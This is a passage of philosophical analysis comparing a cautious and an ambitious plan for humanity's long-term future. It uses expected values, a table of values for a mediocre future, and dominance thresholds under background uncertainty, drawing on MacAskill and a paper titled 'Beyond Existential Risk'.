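MacAskill distinguishes between *surviving*, whether humanity has a long future, and *flourishing*, how good that future is if it does. Some choices trade one for the other. Suppose a world government can choose between two plans. The cautious plan gives humanity a 95 percent chance of surviving with a mediocre future. The ambitious plan gives it a 32 percent chance of a near-best future worth G and a 48 percent chance of the same mediocre future, for a total survival chance of 80 percent. Under either plan, humanity otherwise goes extinct, which is worth zero.

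Which plan is better depends on how good the mediocre future is. The last column gives the Laplace spread at which the plan with the higher expected value also dominates.

| Value of the mediocre future | Expected value, cautious | Expected value, ambitious | Better on average | Dominates from a spread of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.32G | Ambitious | 0 |
| 0.2G | 0.19G | 0.42G | Ambitious | 0.24G |
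| 0.5G | 0.48G | 0.56G | Ambitious | 0.91G |
| 0.65G | 0.62G | 0.63G | Ambitious | 5G |
| 0.8G | 0.76G | 0.70G | Cautious | 1.03G |
| G | 0.95G | 0.80G | Cautious | 0 |

*Beyond Existential Risk*, a paper on how to improve the long-term future, objects to treating futures as either excellent or worthless. In this example, treating them that way would settle the choice even without background uncertainty. The government would have to choose the ambitious plan if it counted the mediocre future as worthless, and the cautious plan if it counted that future as excellent, though the mediocre future is neither.

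If the mediocre future has an intermediate value, background uncertainty matters again. If that future is worth 0.2G, the ambitious plan is more than twice as good on average, and a risk-averse government must adopt it even when the background spread is only a quarter as wide as the stake. At 0.65G, the two plans are nearly equal on average, and a risk-averse government may choose the cautious one unless the spread is at least five times the stake. At 0.8G, the cautious plan is better on average, and even a risk-loving government cannot choose the ambitious one if the spread is slightly wider than the stake.

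How the ambitious plan fails also matters. It gives humanity a 15-point lower chance of survival than the cautious plan. Suppose that extra 15-point risk were of a takeover future worth −G instead of extinction. With a mediocre future worth 0.2G, the ambitious plan would still be better on average, at 0.27G against 0.19G, but it would dominate only if the spread were at least about 4G, rather than 0.24G. A government with a spread equal to G, which would have to choose the ambitious plan if failure meant extinction, could therefore refuse it if failure meant such a takeover.
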